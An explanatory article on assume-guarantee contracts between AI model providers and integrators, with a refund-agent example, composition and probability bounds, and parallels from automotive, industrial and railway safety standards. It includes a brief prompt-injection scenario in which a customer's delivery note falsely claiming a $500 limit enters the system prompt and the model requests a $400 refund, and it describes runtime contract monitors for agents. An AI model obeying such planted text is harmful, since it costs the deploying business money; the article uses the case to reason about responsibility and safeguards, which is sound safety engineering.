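# Assume-guarantee contracts between AI models and their deployments

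## What is an assume-guarantee contract?

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. It pairs a guarantee about what the part will do with an assumption about its surroundings that must hold for the guarantee to apply. Engineers of embedded systems (the computers inside cars, aircraft and machinery) use these contracts to reason about a whole product when different firms make its parts. AI products now have a similar structure, since the firm that trains a model is often not the firm that deploys it.

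Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service agent for its online shop. The agent answers questions about orders and may issue refunds of up to $100 without staff approval. The retailer rents access to the agent's language model over the internet from the AI company that trained it. The company's other customers use the same model to draft letters, write code and tutor schoolchildren. A large model like this, trained for no single purpose and built into many products, is called a foundation model. The AI company is the provider, and the retailer is the integrator.

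The two firms know and control different things. The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and which safeguards it applies on its own servers, such as filters on inputs and outputs. It can also replace the model with a newer version. It does not know the retailer's refund policy, whether the payment software would stop a $5,000 refund, or whether anyone reads the transcripts. The retailer knows these things because it writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), chooses the agent's tools and decides when a person steps in. But it cannot inspect the model, and it sees only the test results the provider shares. Neither firm alone knows enough to establish a claim such as "this agent will not give money away".

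### The definition

A contract divides the claim between the two firms. For the refund agent, the assumption A is that the system prompt states the $100 limit throughout every conversation and that customers' text reaches the model only as customer messages. The guarantee G is that the model never requests a refund above $100.

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, made this kind of statement exact by treating everything as a set of runs. A run is one complete history of a system, with the value of every variable from start to finish. One run of the refund agent is one conversation, including the tool calls and their results. The assumption is the set of runs in which the condition on the surroundings holds, and the guarantee is the set of runs in which the component does what it should. A contract is the pair C = (A, G). The component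 is a set of runs too, M, which contains every history it could produce. It satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every run of M inside A also lies inside G. An equivalent form is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all runs outside A. The two agree because any run of the component either lies in A, and then the first formula places it in G, or lies outside A, and then it belongs to ¬A already. Both amount to saying that M contains no run in which the assumption is true and the guarantee false. Only a run like that is a breach.

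An environment E is valid for the contract when E ⊆ A, meaning that every run E permits is in A (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, *Contract Theories*, lecture slides, 2015). The model's environment is everything around it, including the retailer's software, the order database, the customers and the staff. Suppose the retailer changes its software so that delivery notes, which customers write, go into the system prompt. The environment becomes invalid on the day of the change, even if no one has yet typed a suspicious note, because it now permits runs outside A. Without this test for environments, the contract would be only an implication and would place no requirement on the retailer.

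The definition has barely changed in two decades. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still defines a valid implementation as one that satisfies A ⇒ G and a valid environment as one that satisfies A. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply the definition to language models, treating an agent's behaviours as the sequences of tool calls it can produce. In their example, which also concerns refunds, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit.

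### When the assumption fails

Suppose a customer of the retailer writes in the delivery note that premium members may claim up to $500. The note ends up in the system prompt, and the model requests a refund of $400. The retailer loses money, and the guarantee is false for this conversation. But the assumption is also false, so the run lies in ¬A and satisfies the contract by definition. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) write in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* that a component "owes nothing when a behavior breaks its assumption".

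Outside A, the contract gives no grounds for predicting what the model will do. It might misbehave, or it might well ignore the note and hold to $100. The monitor that Xiao and colleagues built gives one of three verdicts on each contract: FAIL when the assumption holds and the agent has broken the guarantee, IDLE when the assumption has failed, and ACTIVE otherwise. Applied to completed refund conversations, their scheme would give the following verdicts.

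| Conversation | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct system prompt, model requests $60 | holds | holds | ACTIVE |
| Correct system prompt, model requests $400 | holds | fails | FAIL |
| False $500 limit in the system prompt, model requests $400 | fails | fails | IDLE |
| False $500 limit in the system prompt, model refuses to exceed $100 | fails | holds | IDLE |

Only the $400 request under a correct prompt counts against the provider. If the prompt was corrupted, the same request is a fault on the retailer's side. The refund itself would look the same in both cases, so someone has to check the prompt to tell which side is at fault.

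Taken literally, the definition judges the run as a whole, so an assumption that fails at the end of a conversation excuses a breach at the beginning. If the model requests $400 under a correct prompt and the false limit enters the prompt ten minutes later, the completed run lies outside A and the model has not violated the contract. The end-of-session verdict of Xiao and colleagues works this way, although their monitor, when it runs live, would already have blocked the $400 request. For a simulated warehouse robot, Damera and colleagues instead count a failure against a component if its assumption had held at every moment up to and including the failure, whatever happened afterwards. Their rule is better for two firms that must settle who caused a loss.

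Vacuous satisfaction also makes it possible to write a worthless contract. If A contains no runs, every component satisfies the contract. Contract theorists rule this out by requiring a contract to be compatible, which means that at least one valid environment exists. Even a compatible contract can be useless in practice. Some imaginable shop could meet the assumption "No customer ever misstates what happened to a parcel", but a guarantee that depends on it would not help any real shop. An integrator therefore has to ask what share of its own traffic falls inside A before it asks how strong G is.

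Contracts at the opposite extreme have an assumption that is always true, so the component must meet its guarantee whatever happens. Ordinary software can often do this. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent proposes $50 when the limit is $42, and the monitor rejects the call before any money moves. If the retailer put the same kind of check in its payment software, it would no longer need the model's promise about refunds above $100. It would still need a promise about $80 refunds to people who are not entitled to them, because a cap on the amount can't catch those.

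Testers cannot establish that a language model will never do something, because its output varies from one run to the next and they can try only a sample of conversations. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore use "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability rather than a proof. The refund contract would then promise that, given A, the model requests more than $100 in at most, say, one conversation in 10,000, so a single bad refund would not refute it. The rate also depends on which conversations take place, so the assumption has to describe the customers. Damera and colleagues have the same problem with their robot. No number of sampled episodes can show that a component meets its contract in every run, so they bound the probability of a violation under the robot's operating conditions.

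### From program proofs to supply chains

The idea began as a way to prove programs correct. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, proposed specifying a piece of code by a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which will then be true when it finishes. For example, a square-root routine has the precondition that its input is not negative.

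Such a pair suits a program that runs alone. When several programs run at once, one can change a variable that another is using, so checking a condition only at the start is no longer enough. In the early 1980s, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy devised rules for this case for processes that exchange messages, and Cliff Jones did so for programs that share memory. In Jones's version, a rely condition limits the interference that a program must tolerate from others while it runs, and a guarantee condition limits the interference it may cause. The refund agent needs conditions that apply throughout the conversation, because a system prompt that is correct at the start may be wrong by the fifth message.

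Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, introduced the metaphor of a commercial contract in the mid-1980s under the name "design by contract". *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) presents it as a way to build reliable object-oriented software. Eiffel's *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions* gives the example of a homeowner and a telephone company. The homeowner must pay the bill, which is the precondition, and the company must then provide the service. The code that calls a routine is like the homeowner, and the routine is like the company. Programmers commonly check the conditions during testing and turn the checks off in the released product, where a caller that violates a precondition may get a wrong answer without warning.

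Work on embedded systems extended contracts to the supply chain. According to Benveniste and colleagues (2007), carmakers and aerospace firms stopped designing most of each product in house in the 1980s and began to buy whole subsystems from suppliers. Errors then surfaced late, when the parts were put together, and caused delays and extra cost. Benveniste and colleagues developed their theory of contracts in SPEEDS, a European research project on design by dispersed teams, partly to separate the firms' responsibilities precisely. Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe contracts as having grown from a technique for specifying software into a central philosophy of systems engineering.

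*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest account of these contracts. It reprints a 2008 industry survey in which integration, testing and verification was the phase of automotive projects most prone to delay, with 63% of tasks late. It attributes this partly to designers relying on hidden assumptions about the rest of the system, which nobody can check against the system's actual properties. With a contract, designers have to write these assumptions down. Rules for combining contracts also make it possible to compute what a set of parts will do together.

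### Why a provider tests before it knows the use

A brake supplier usually works from a carmaker's specification for a particular vehicle. A foundation-model provider works in the opposite order. It trains and tests the model and then opens access, and only after that do thousands of integrators design their products, which they go on changing and rarely show to the provider. Benveniste and colleagues note in their slides that the environment is often unknown at design time and that a component cannot constrain it. (Makers of some car and railway parts face the same problem, and certify the part against conditions of use that they write themselves.)

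So the provider has to invent an environment for its tests, including a scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it prompts, splits up tasks and runs its tool calls. In the refund agent, the scaffold is the retailer's program that takes a customer's message, looks up the order, passes both to the model, reads the reply and sends any refund request to the payment system. The model's request has no effect until the scaffold acts on it. When the provider measures how often the model requests improper refunds, it uses its own scaffold, prompts and imitation customers. The retailer's will be different, and the measured rate applies to the retailer's deployment only to the extent that the differences don't affect it. An assumption in the contract can record which differences matter.

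The retailer needs the result for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim might be that losses from improper refunds will stay below a sum the retailer can bear. Smaller claims support it. One is that the payment software rejects anything above $100, which the retailer can show by testing its own code. Another is that the model seldom requests refunds for customers who are not entitled to them. The retailer has little evidence for this because it did not build the model, but it can use the provider's guarantee as support. In return, the assumption becomes a further claim in the safety case, and the retailer has to support it with evidence about its own prompts, tools and customers.

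### Technical and legal contracts

The provider and the retailer will also have a legal contract, usually the provider's terms of service. A legal contract consists of obligations that the parties accept, with remedies if one of them defaults, and a court can enforce it. An assume-guarantee contract is a claim about how a system behaves, and it is true or false regardless of what the parties have signed or agreed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Contracts in System Development* (2023) lists what all kinds of contracts have in common: two parties, a property they agree on and a method for verifying it. For an assume-guarantee contract, that method is a proof, a test or a monitor rather than a judge's ruling.

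A provider can give a technical guarantee without accepting legal liability, or the reverse. The provider's terms may exclude all liability for what the model does, and the refund guarantee may still be true and useful to the retailer's engineers. Or the provider may accept liability for any refund above $100, in which case the retailer recovers its money but learns nothing about how often to expect the loss. Breaking a condition also affects the guarantee and the legal duties differently. Once delivery notes reach the system prompt, the technical guarantee immediately stops applying to the conversations concerned, without anyone having to give notice or prove fault, while the provider's legal duties, such as protecting customers' data, may continue unchanged.

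Engineers have nonetheless wanted to use technical and legal contracts together. The 2015 slides use the phrase "contracts for contracts" for technical contracts that complement the legal ones between a manufacturer and its suppliers. In the 2018 monograph, Benveniste and colleagues write that a recurrent cause of failures that send work back and forth between firms is an incomplete description of the conditions in which the supplier's part will operate. The description may omit failure rates, for example, or interference through shared resources. They conclude that the commercial contract itself should state the assumptions about the design context explicitly.

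## How do the guarantees of separate parts add up?

The retailer cannot work out what its refund agent will cost from a guarantee about the model alone, because the agent also includes the retailer's own software. One piece of that software, the limiter, checks each refund request before payment and rejects any above $100. If the limiter keeps no record of past requests and the model sends four requests for $100 on one order, all four go through and the retailer loses $400. Such a limiter caps the loss on an order at $100 only if the model requests at most one refund per order, and the retailer relies on the provider for that. Contract theorists have rules for deriving the guarantee of a combined system from the guarantees of its parts.

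### Composing the model and the limiter

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A₁: the system prompt stays correct | G₁: at most one refund request per order |
| Limiter | A₂: at most one refund request per order | G₂: at most $100 paid out per order |

Before combining the two contracts, the retailer puts each into saturated form. This means replacing the guarantee G with

G′ = G ∪ ¬A,

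which is the set that a satisfying component has to stay inside anyway, so the change rules no component in or out. For the model, G₁′ contains the runs with at most one request per order and also every run with a corrupted prompt. For the limiter, G₂′ contains the runs in which no order costs more than $100 and also every run in which some order attracts a second request.

Benveniste and colleagues then define the composed contract (A, G) as

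G = G₁′ ∩ G₂′

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁′ ∩ G₂′).

The composed guarantee is that both parts meet their saturated guarantees, G₁′ and G₂′. When the prompt is correct, a run in G₁′ has at most one request per order. If the run is also in G₂′, no order costs more than $100, which is what the retailer wanted. Without saturation, a run with a corrupted prompt and two requests for one order would breach the composed contract, even though neither part had broken its own.

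The first term of the assumption, A₁ ∩ A₂, would be too demanding by itself, because the surroundings of the pair would then have to stop the model from making a second request, which the model's own contract already covers. The second term adds every run in which one of the parts has broken its saturated guarantee. For the retailer, A therefore consists of all runs with a correct prompt, plus the runs in which the limiter pays out more than $100 on an order after a single request. A working limiter never produces runs of the latter kind, so the retailer only has to keep the prompt correct. The condition about single requests has dropped out because the model's guarantee now covers it (engineers say that the guarantee "discharges" the limiter's assumption).

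Benveniste and colleagues also prove that if each part satisfies its own contract, the two parts together satisfy the composed contract. So the retailer can reason about the whole agent without inspecting the model, as long as the provider's claim about the model is true.

### Replacing a part, and several promises about one part

Providers often update their models, and the retailer needs to know when a new version can replace the old one. For contracts in saturated form, (A, G) refines (A*, G*) when A ⊇ A* and G ⊆ G*, meaning that it assumes no more than (A*, G*) and guarantees at least as much. Any component that satisfies (A, G) then also satisfies (A*, G*), and any environment that is valid for (A*, G*) is also valid for (A, G).

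Suppose the new model keeps to one request per order even when customers' delivery notes reach the system prompt. Its contract refines the old one, and the retailer can switch without redoing the argument above. Now suppose the new model makes fewer errors, but the provider tested it only with system prompts under 2,000 words. Its guarantee is stronger, but so is its assumption, so its contract does not refine the old one. A retailer with a 5,000-word prompt would lose its guarantee by upgrading.

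One model can also have several contracts. Alongside the refund promise, the provider might promise that the model never reveals one customer's address to another, on the assumption that the order database returns only the current customer's records. The conjunction of two contracts on one component is

(A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁′ ∩ G₂′).

The assumptions combine by union here because each promise is useful whenever its own assumption holds. If the prompt is corrupted, the refund promise no longer applies, but the privacy promise still does. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit with a separate monitor. If the control unit has no fault, the system's output is correct, and if the monitor has no fault, one particular dangerous output never occurs. The conjunction of the two contracts assumes only that the control unit and the monitor are not both faulty at the same time.

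Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, rebuilt these definitions in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. They proved that the formulas for refinement and conjunction agree with the more general notions behind them. (Their printed formula for conjunction has union and intersection the wrong way round, while the version that Coq checked is correct.)

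An integrator often starts with a target for the whole system and a part that it cannot change. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes an operation called the quotient, which gives the least demanding specification that the missing part must meet. If the retailer's target is that no order costs more than $100 while the prompt is correct, and it has the model's contract, the quotient is roughly the limiter's contract in the table. The retailer can compute this from the provider's published terms before it writes any code.

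### Circular arguments

So far the dependence has run one way, with the limiter relying on the model and the model on the prompt, but two parties can also rely on each other. The provider may argue that its model is safe enough for refunds because integrators review the transcripts. The retailer may review one transcript in 500 and consider that enough because the provider has shown that the model is safe. Each argument works if the other's conclusion is true, but neither party has any other reason to believe that conclusion.

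Two contracts that each assume what the other guarantees establish little when composed. Let X be the runs in which the model behaves safely and Y the runs in which the review is adequate. The model's contract (Y, X) assumes Y and guarantees X, and the review's contract (X, Y) does the reverse. The saturated guarantees are X ∪ ¬Y and Y ∪ ¬X, and their intersection is the set of runs in which both claims hold or neither does. The composed assumption simplifies to X ∪ Y, so at least one of the claims must already hold. If the model is unsafe and the review is too thin, both contracts are vacuously true because their assumptions fail.

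Some circular arguments are sound. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out general conditions for this in the 1990s. Roughly, the assumptions must be safety properties, meaning that any violation happens at an identifiable moment, and each part must keep its promise for at least one step longer than its assumption has held. In a standard example, two programs repeatedly copy each other's variable, and both variables start at zero. Each program keeps its own variable at zero as long as the other's has been zero so far. Both variables therefore stay at zero forever. If either ever changed, the program that made the first change would have broken its promise, because the other's variable had been zero until then.

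The same reasoning fails when, for example, each program guarantees that its variable will eventually become one if the other's does. Both variables can stay at zero forever without either program violating its guarantee.

The provider and the retailer cannot use the sound version of the argument. Its step-by-step reasoning needs a starting point, and nobody has established a time when the model was safe or the review adequate. Adequacy also describes a whole practice rather than an event, so if the review was too thin from the first day, there was never a first failure to trace. They can solve this by getting evidence for one claim that doesn't rely on the other. The retailer could plant 100 faulty transcripts among the real ones and count how many its reviewers find, which measures the review whether or not the model is safe.

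Even a sound circular argument gives a weaker overall guarantee when the promises are probabilistic. If each of two parts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the first to fail at any given step, a 20-step conversation has at most a 0.4% chance of going wrong (2 × 20 × 0.0001).

### Adding and multiplying failure rates

Since a guarantee about a language model is usually a bound on a failure rate, the retailer has to combine probabilities as well as sets. Let p₁ be the probability that the model keeps its guarantee and p₂ the probability that the limiter keeps its own. The chain rule gives the probability that both do:

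P(both) = p₁ × P(limiter keeps its guarantee, given that the model did).

This is always exact, but someone has to measure the conditional probability on conversations that have been through the model. A provider and an integrator who test their parts separately have only p₁ and p₂. They can then use the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, which for m parts is

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1).

The chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates. If two parts each succeed 99% of the time, both succeed at least 98% of the time, however their failures are related.

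Engineers often multiply the rates instead, which gives 98.01% and is correct only if the failures are independent. The difference hardly matters here, because the system needs both parts to work, and even in the worst case, where they never fail together, it works 98% of the time. The difference matters much more when one part is the backup for another. The retailer pays a single refund above $100 only if the model requests it and the limiter also lets it through. If each fails in 1% of conversations, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%. But suppose the system prompt and the limiter both read the limit from one settings file, and someone types 1000 instead of 100. The two parts can then fail in the same conversations, and the true rate could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the estimate.

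### Testing the independence assumption

Agent Behavioral Contracts is a framework for writing contracts for AI agents and enforcing them at run time. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj introduced it in a paper of his own earlier in 2026. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate it and test one of its main assumptions. The framework separates hard rules, which the agent may never break, from soft rules, which it may break for a short time. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if, given that the preconditions hold at the start,

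- with probability at least p, it follows every hard rule throughout the session;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

For the refund agent, a hard rule could be the $100 limit, and ten soft rules could cover things like tone and quoting the order number. With δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the agent must follow at least eight of the ten soft rules, and if it slips below eight, it has three turns to recover. (Bensalem and colleagues, whose architecture is discussed below, instead use δ for a confidence level.) The preconditions concern only the initial state, so a session still meets them if the prompt becomes corrupted later.

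In the first paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested seven models over 1,980 sessions. Agents with contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, and they followed the hard rules 88% to 100% of the time. The detection result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent without contracts cannot report soft violations at all. To combine two agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues multiplied the agents' success rates and the success rate of the handoff between them. This requires that, after a successful handoff, the second agent's success does not depend on what happened inside the first, a condition Bhardwaj had not tested.

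The second paper tests it with 18,000 generated tasks in retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code, rather than a language model, scored both. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second agent ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from a different company, for 6,000 tasks each.

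| Second agent | Both fail, if independent | Both failed, as measured | Share of tasks with any failure on which both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Different model, different company | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

With the same model in both roles, 90% of the tasks that defeated either agent defeated both. A different model reduced the overlap. A different company brought no consistent further gain, contrary to what the researchers had predicted in advance. (The same-company figure in the last column is low partly because the smaller model failed on half of all tasks, often alone.)

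Multiplying the two agents' success rates is dangerous when the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes. In the same-model figures, the agents failed together two and a half times as often as multiplication predicts, so the estimate is far too optimistic. If the retailer instead needs both agents to succeed, the estimate is far too cautious, because multiplication predicts success on 38% of tasks and the measured figure was 60%.

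Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. But the association also appeared in smaller experiments in which the agents worked side by side and never saw each other's output, so the handoff can't be the whole explanation. It is less clear how far the numbers apply to better models, because these agents failed on more than a third of their tasks and a provider would promise a far lower failure rate. In a further run of 1,901 tasks, the first agent used Grok 4.5 and failed only 33 times, and the second agent also failed on all 33 of those tasks. That run again involved a handoff, and the number of failures is small.

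The researchers also looked for a way to certify a combined system without assuming independence. The Fréchet–Bonferroni bound needs no such assumption, but it is often useless at these failure rates. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, it guarantees only that the joint success rate is at least zero. Their alternative finds the lowest joint success rate consistent with records of how often individual agents, pairs and triples succeeded on the same tasks, allowing for sampling error. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53% of the time. The certified minimum was 25% using records of individual agents and pairs, and 41% when triples were included.

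Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures occur together did worse. In simulations where that model was subtly wrong, a lower bound that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number. Where possible, the simplest method is to run all the parts together on the same tasks and count the failures of the whole system. A retailer can do this with the model and its limiter, but the provider cannot because it has no access to the limiter.

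### A three-layer architecture

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture*, propose arranging an agent's safeguards in layers so that each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver sends a care-home robot to check on residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's intent and the home's rules before the robot acts, and would reject a visit during rest hours. An operational layer then checks whether the current surroundings meet the conditions the robot is certified for, and blocks Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. A functional layer controls the robot's movements, for instance by stopping it when a resident steps into the corridor.

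The argument for three layers is that information becomes available at different times. No one can check the state of Room 15 before observing it, or the robot's path before it moves. A single check at any one moment must therefore either miss something or contain the other checks, which then can't be certified separately. This argument is convincing for robots. It is less clear that the refund agent needs three layers, since it has no physical movements to control, although the limiter does act later than any check on the prompt.

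The chain rule gives the probability of safe operation as the product of the three layers' conditional success rates. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, chosen with published results for similar components in mind. The Fréchet–Bonferroni bound gives a minimum of 77%, and multiplying the three rates gives 78.7%. If the earlier layers remove plans that would have caused trouble later, so that the second and third layers succeed on 94% and 96% of what reaches them, the chain rule gives 85.7%.

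Two of the paper's calculations need correcting. Its tighter minimum of 83.0%, which adds back the cases in which each pair of layers fails together, is a maximum, because it gives too much credit for cases in which all three layers fail. The paper's exact figure on the same inputs is 82.6%. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid minimum of 81%. The two supposedly exact figures, 82.6% and 85.7%, differ because their inputs are incompatible. The 94% figure implies that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, while the other calculation uses 2%. Neither error affects the argument for layers, but both show how easily such bounds go wrong when nobody has measured the joint failures.

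The paper contains no experiments. It acknowledges that nobody yet has a sound method for estimating the conditional rates for language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another and whose layers may share one underlying model. It also says that the structure of the contracts survives a model update, but all the rates have to be estimated again.

### When the assumption sometimes fails

None of these results includes a measurement of how often a guarantee's assumption fails in a real deployment. For the retailer that number can matter more than the model's failure rate. A failure happens either in a conversation where A holds or in one where it does not, and in the worst case every conversation outside A fails. So

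P(fail) ≤ P(fail given A) × P(A) + P(not A).

Suppose the model makes a second refund request in 0.1% of conversations with a correct prompt, and the prompt is corrupted in 2% of conversations. Then the model makes a second request in at most 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.02, or about 2.1%, of conversations.

| Change | Failure rate under A | Conversations outside A | Bound on overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
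| None | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Provider halves the model's failure rate | 0.05% | 2% | 2.05% |
| Retailer halves the assumption failures | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |

The bound would still be 2% even if the model were perfect. A careful retailer can also reach 2%. If a guarantee depends on ten conditions and each fails in 0.2% of conversations, the failures can add up to 2%, by the same arithmetic as the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound.

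The bound is pessimistic, since a model with a corrupted prompt will often behave well anyway. If it fails in 10% of conversations outside A, the overall failure rate is about 0.3%. When the failure rate outside A is above roughly 5%, halving the assumption failures reduces the overall rate more than a better model would, and below that the better model helps more. A provider that tests its model only under A has no estimate of the failure rate outside A, and would need to test with the assumption deliberately broken to get one. The retailer can also protect itself without knowing this rate. If its limiter recorded earlier refunds, the limit of $100 per order would hold whatever the prompt contained and however many requests the model sent.

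## How do other industries certify a part before its use is known?

Chip companies also test their products before they know what customers will build with them. The same model of microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, may control a car's brakes, airbags or windows, or a factory machine. Each buyer needs evidence that the chip is safe enough for its own product, but the chip company cannot study every product. Safety engineers have developed procedures for this situation, and the most relevant one comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles.

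### Safety elements out of context

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 normally start with the vehicle and work down to the parts. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), a guideline to the standard, uses the airbag as an example. The hazard is that the airbag inflates without a crash, and the safety goal is to prevent this. Engineers give each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and whether people could still avoid harm. They then design the parts to meet the goal, for instance with two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits that must both close. The ASIL determines how rigorously each firm must develop its part.

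A chip company that starts work before anyone has designed the airbag has no hazard to begin from. ISO 26262 allows it to develop the chip as a safety element out of context, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as a safety-related element "not developed in the context of a specific item". An item is a complete vehicle function, with at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues set out the order of work in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*:

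1. The supplier invents the missing context. It assumes which safety requirements a carmaker would set for the part and what the rest of the system would look like.
2. It develops and tests the part against those requirements.
3. It delivers the part with its evidence and a list of assumptions of use, which are conditions that the integrator must meet.
4. The integrator checks each assumption against the real vehicle.

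If an assumption does not match, the integrator carries out a change analysis. If the analysis shows that the difference does not affect the safety goals, nobody has to act. Otherwise the carmaker has to change its system or the supplier has to change the part. The second edition of the standard, which ISO published in 2018, keeps this procedure.

An assessor can examine the supplier's work in advance, but ISO considers this an assessment of limited scope. Only an assessment of the whole item, which the carmaker usually arranges, can establish that the item is safe.

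### What the assumptions look like

STMicroelectronics' *SPC574K72xx safety manual* (2014) is a 109-page guide to using one microcontroller in functions graded up to ASIL D. The company labels each condition an "Assumption". One is that "An external watchdog shall exist to detect failures completely disabling the SPC574K72xx". A watchdog is a separate device that expects a regular signal and moves the system to a safe state if the signal stops. The chip needs one because it cannot report its own loss of power. Another assumption is "Debugging will be disabled in the field", since debugging tools can halt the processor or overwrite its memory. A third sets the length of a trip at 12 hours, the longest that the chip may run without a restart. A taxi that two drivers share around the clock without switching off the electronics would violate this assumption.

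STMicroelectronics also assumes that the car will stay safe for 10 milliseconds after the chip fails. Its main guarantee, which relies on this assumption, is that the chip will not spend 10 milliseconds or more outside its four safe states: without power, in reset, working correctly, or signalling an internal error. The company promises that a failure will take one of a few known forms, not that the chip will keep working, and it assumes that the car reacts safely to each form. The guarantee therefore does not help a carmaker whose steering becomes dangerous when the chip switches off.

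An integrator that cannot meet an assumption can still use the company's analysis of how the chip fails if it does one of three things. It can show that another measure works equally well, show that the assumption is irrelevant because its product does not use that part of the chip, or, failing both, estimate how much the failure rate rises. Microchip gives its customers the same choices, and both companies regard their analysis as invalid for a customer who does none of these. The third choice goes beyond the definition of a contract, under which a component guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. It is available because the chip company can supply a list of the ways the chip fails, with a rate for each.

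The chip itself detects some violations. For example, it signals a fault if someone activates its factory test mode. But it cannot detect whether anyone has fitted the watchdog, so the carmaker has to confirm that.

### Factories and railways

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems in factories and other plants, and the car industry adapted it as ISO 26262. A supplier that claims a part complies with IEC 61508 must give customers a safety manual that covers, among other things, the part's failure modes, failure rates and constraints on use. The standard has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. In STMicroelectronics' *STM32MP1 series safety manual* (2023), the level the chips can reach depends on how the customer arranges them. One chip can reach SIL 2. Two chips, with a separate component that votes on their outputs, can reach SIL 3 if each meets every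 condition for SIL 2. Customers may run safety functions on only one of the chip's two kinds of processor.

Suppliers of railway signalling equipment, who work under EN 50129, call their conditions of use safety-related application conditions. The standard distinguishes safety cases for a generic product, a type of installation and one actual installation. CRR, the Irish railway regulator, tells applicants that only a case for the actual project can support an approval.

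Under CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2018), the edition of EN 50129 that CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) has superseded, a firm that builds on someone else's product must address every condition in that product's safety case. It must either show that it has met the condition or add it to its own list for the next firm. Suppose a device that counts train wheels comes with the condition that staff inspect the track before resetting the device. The firm that builds the signalling system cannot inspect the track, so it must pass the condition on to the railway.

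AI products often have such intermediaries too. The retailer might buy its refund agent from a software firm that builds on the provider's model. That firm can ensure that customers' text reaches the model only as customer messages. It cannot make the retailer's staff read transcripts, so under the railway rule it would have to give the retailer that condition in writing.

### Strong and weak contracts

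Šljivo and colleagues separate the conditions that apply to every customer from those that matter only to a customer who wants an extra guarantee. A strong contract (A, G) pairs a guarantee G with assumptions A that must hold wherever anyone uses the component. A weak contract (B, H) adds a guarantee H that applies only where the assumptions B also hold. They applied the idea to software that two different construction machines share, which moves the lifting arm to a preset position. A property such as the accuracy of an algorithm may depend on the physical properties of the machine, so it belongs in a weak contract.

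The provider of the refund agent's model could write its promises in the same way.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Customers' text reaches the model only as customer messages | At most one refund request per order |
| Weak | The system prompt has fewer than 2,000 words | A request above $100 in at most one conversation in 10,000 |

A retailer with a longer prompt would keep the first guarantee but lose the second. With weak contracts, every deployment must satisfy A, and one that also satisfies B gets H as well. Under a conjunction of the two contracts, a deployment that satisfied only B would also be a valid environment. Weak contracts would suit a provider with thousands of integrators, because it could promise more to those whose deployments resemble its tests while keeping the basic promise to the rest.

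Šljivo and colleagues also attach the supporting evidence to each contract, so that an integrator can include in its safety case only what applies to its product. They do not expect engineers to express every assumption formally, and their contracts mix formal conditions with ordinary sentences.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its flight path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement and orientation. One function in this software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because of an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5.

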